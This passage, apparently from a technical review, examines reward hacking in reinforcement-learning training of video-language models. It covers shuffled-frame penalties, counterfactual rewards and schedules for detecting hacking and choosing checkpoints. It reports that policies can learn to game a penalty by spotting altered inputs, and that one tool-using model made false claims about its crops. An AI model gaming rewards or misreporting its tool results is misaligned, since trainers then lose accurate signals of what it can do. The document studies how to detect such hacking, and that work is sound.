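Even the 13-point increase may not mean that the model uses the video better. A correct answer earns the full reward whenever the model answers differently on the shuffled video, even if that second answer is absurd. A policy could learn to recognize shuffled videos and change its answer, as it could with PAPO's masked images. One could test this by shuffling videos and asking the penalized model questions that don't depend on order, such as the color of someone's shirt. If its accuracy fell on those too, the penalty would have taught it to make mistakes.

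### Did the questions need frame order?

Xu described the test questions as depending on the order of actions and events, but did not check whether each one needs ordered frames. Shuffling the frames leaves many clues intact. For example, if one frame shows a full glass and another shows the same glass empty, a viewer can work out in any order that someone drank from it.

Other work suggests that many NExT-QA questions have this property. *Breaking Down Video LLM Benchmarks* (Feng, Lai and colleagues, 2025) found that shuffling barely changed several models' scores on NExT-QA, and GPT-4o did slightly better. Without any video, GPT-4o answered up to half of the questions correctly. *What Happens When* (2025) reports that two models kept over 82% of their accuracy across nine video benchmarks after shuffling.

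Sadhu and Cooper (2026), in *What Do Verifiable Rewards Teach Video-Language Models About Time?*, tested the same model as Xu on 300 NExT-QA questions about time. They compared ordered and shuffled frames 41 times, across four models and three test sets. In 38 of these comparisons, the 95% interval for the advantage of ordered frames included zero. The three exceptions all involved the smaller Qwen3-VL-4B. The intervals were typically about 10 points wide, so the study could have missed a modest advantage.

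Qwen3-VL uses frame order when a question requires it. Rahman (2026), in *What Does a Temporal Benchmark Score Measure?*, found that shuffling the frames lowered its accuracy by 37 points on questions about how something changes and by 30 points on questions about the order of events. On questions about speed, shuffling lowered accuracy by only 1 point, but showing the model a single frame lowered it by 11. A model may therefore need several frames and still give the same answer when they are out of order. *Watch, Don't Glance* (2026) likewise warns that if shuffling has almost no effect, that doesn't prove the model ignores information about time.

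The jump from 0.76 to 0.91 may therefore have a harmless explanation. If training makes a model more reliable on questions that don't need frame order, it will more often give the same correct answer both times. Xu reports accuracy only after the scores leveled off, so we can't tell whether accuracy jumped along with the visual-hacking score. A shortcut could also explain the jump, and the shuffle test can't distinguish between the two explanations.

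### Does an early penalty work better?

In three more runs, Xu took checkpoints from the unpenalized run and trained each for another 50 steps with λ at 1. The visual-hacking score fell to 0.60 when the penalty began before the jump, and to between 0.74 and 0.78 when it began during the jump. When the penalty began after the jump, the score stayed between about 0.78 and 0.88. Xu calls the early period a "critical intervention window".

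The main run with λ at 1 weakens this conclusion. It had the penalty from the first step, yet its score still climbed to about 0.89 before falling to 0.67, which shows that the penalty can reverse a rise given enough time. The late intervention might also have worked with more than 50 steps. Each penalty strength and starting time had only one run, apart from the two seeds without a penalty, and all the runs used one model. Starting a correction early is sensible because it has little downside, but the evidence for a critical period is weak.

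### Rewarding changes only where they belong

The reward in *Learning Spatiotemporal Sensitivity in Video LLMs via Counterfactual Reinforcement Learning* (Du, Liu and colleagues, 2026) avoids the main problem with Xu's penalty. Before training, a text-only model decides whether reversing or mirroring each video would change the correct answer. During training, the policy answers questions about both the original and the altered video. For the altered video, it earns reward for a different answer if the answer should change, and only for the original answer if it should not. A correct answer to the original video always earns more than a wrong one.

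They tested this method, CRPO, on 1,507 pairs of videos that share a question but have different correct answers. For Qwen3-VL-8B, pair accuracy was 50.4% before training, 52.4% after ordinary GRPO and 58.1% after CRPO. CRPO samples twice as many responses per video question, but that doesn't explain its advantage. In a comparison on a 4B model, GRPO with its number of responses also doubled reached 50.2%, while CRPO reached 54.8%.

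Ordinary GRPO therefore slightly improved this model's ability to follow motion and order. Du and colleagues trained on a mixture of text, images and video, which may be one reason their result looks different from Xu's. Someone watching the reward curves would not have seen CRPO's benefit, because its answer reward rose more slowly than GRPO's and ended at about the same level.

An earlier method, T-GRPO from *Video-R1* (2025), gives correct responses a bonus when the model does better with ordered frames than shuffled ones. Du and colleagues point out that GRPO's normalization can cancel this bonus. If two of five responses are correct and each earns 1.3 instead of 1, their advantage is still +1.22. T-GRPO nevertheless reached 54.5% with an 8B model, so the bonus may not always cancel, or the method may help in some other way.

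### What to prepare before training

A trainer first needs a held-out set of paired examples that test the intended skill, where the two examples in each pair have different correct answers. For video, the second clip might be the first one played backwards, as long as the reversed event is plausible. The set has to be large enough to detect a small loss. With 600 pairs, Ye and colleagues' estimate of the 4.8-point loss had a 95% interval from 1.7 to 8.2 points. With 150 pairs, the interval would be about twice as wide and would include zero.

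If such pairs aren't available, the sorting method from Feng and colleagues can serve as a fallback. It discards questions that both GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro answer without the video. Among the rest, a question counts as temporal if at least one of the two models answers correctly when the frames are in order but incorrectly when they are shuffled. Some unsuitable questions will still pass because of lucky guesses.

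The trainer should also score the untrained model on every test. Scoring a few undesirable responses by hand, as suggested for Yao and colleagues' rewards, would have exposed the flaw in Xu's penalty within minutes.

### What to measure during training

The measurements in this schedule come from problems that researchers have observed, but the exact intervals are a matter of judgment:

| Interval | What to measure | Reason |
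|---|---|---|
| Every step | Each part of the reward, entropy, response length, share of unreadable answers | The rollouts already exist, so this costs almost nothing |
| Every 5 steps until step 50, then every 25 | Pair accuracy, and accuracy with blank images or shuffled frames | Xu's jump took about 8 steps, while Ye and colleagues' loss took well over 100 |
| Every 50 steps | Benchmark accuracy, accuracy on realistic images or videos, and a human reading of high-reward responses | These tests take longer, and the changes are often gradual |

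Unreadable answers should be counted separately from wrong ones because they can look like a loss of skill. Sadhu and Cooper found that Qwen3-VL-8B scored 7.9 points lower on NExT-QA after GRPO than after supervised fine-tuning. But about 10% of the GRPO model's answers were unreadable, and on questions where both models gave readable answers, the difference disappeared.

The tests should also include realistic material. After GRPO on computer-generated videos of colliding objects, another Qwen3-VL-8B model improved from 37.1% to 41.9% on similar videos, an uncertain gain, but its accuracy on the NExT-QA questions fell from 70.7% to 44.0%. Adding real videos to the training data prevented most of that loss.

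People reading high-reward responses should concentrate on questions where the reward has recently risen, which is where Yao and colleagues measure their newly rewarded failure rate. If the model uses tools, they should also check its claims about the returned crops, because DeepEyes made false claims more often while its accuracy improved.

The number of steps is only a rough guide, because a step used 240 questions in some of Ye and colleagues' runs and 512 in others. If frequent testing is impractical, a trainer can save checkpoints often but test only a few, then search the saved checkpoints between any two that differ. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses such a search to find when hacking began, because a single response may look fine until someone compares it with earlier ones.

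*SimHack* (2026) tries to predict, before the main run, when hacking will start, using a small number of reference runs. It defines the start as the first step at which at least half of the sampled rollouts hack. This definition gives a clear target for prediction, but a trainer would want to intervene well before that step.

### When to stop and which checkpoint to keep

A reasonable rule is to pause when pair accuracy falls more than 3 points below its best value in the run, retest on a second set of pairs, and stop if the loss is still there. This rule would have paused both of Ye and colleagues' long runs at step 300, when geometry accuracy was still far above its starting level. The 3-point threshold is a judgment made after seeing those runs, so they support it only weakly.

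Stopping at once is justified if reward falls while entropy rises and the text becomes nonsensical, because this happened when PAPO collapsed. If accuracy rises as much with blank images as with real ones, the trainer should pause and inspect the questions. If more answers stay the same after shuffling, that is a reason to test reversed pairs, but not to add a penalty immediately. A flat reward curve is no reason to stop while held-out performance is still improving.

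After stopping, it is probably best to return to the last good checkpoint and fix the questions or the reward before continuing. This is also a judgment, since Xu's single late intervention is weak evidence that correcting the current model would fail.

The last checkpoint is often a poor choice. In both of Ye and colleagues' long runs, step 200 was better than step 400 on geometry and on the plots. The choice between steps 150 and 200 depends on what the model is for. From step 150 to step 200, the geometry score rose 2.0 points in the first run and 5.0 in the second, while pair accuracy fell 1.5 points in the first and 2.1 in the second. A developer who cares only about geometry scores would choose step 200. One who also needs the model to read diagrams could exclude every checkpoint with lower pair accuracy than the untrained model, then keep the best remaining one on the benchmark, which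 was step 150 in both runs. The chosen checkpoint then needs a final test on new questions, because the highest of several noisy scores tends to overstate how good the model is.
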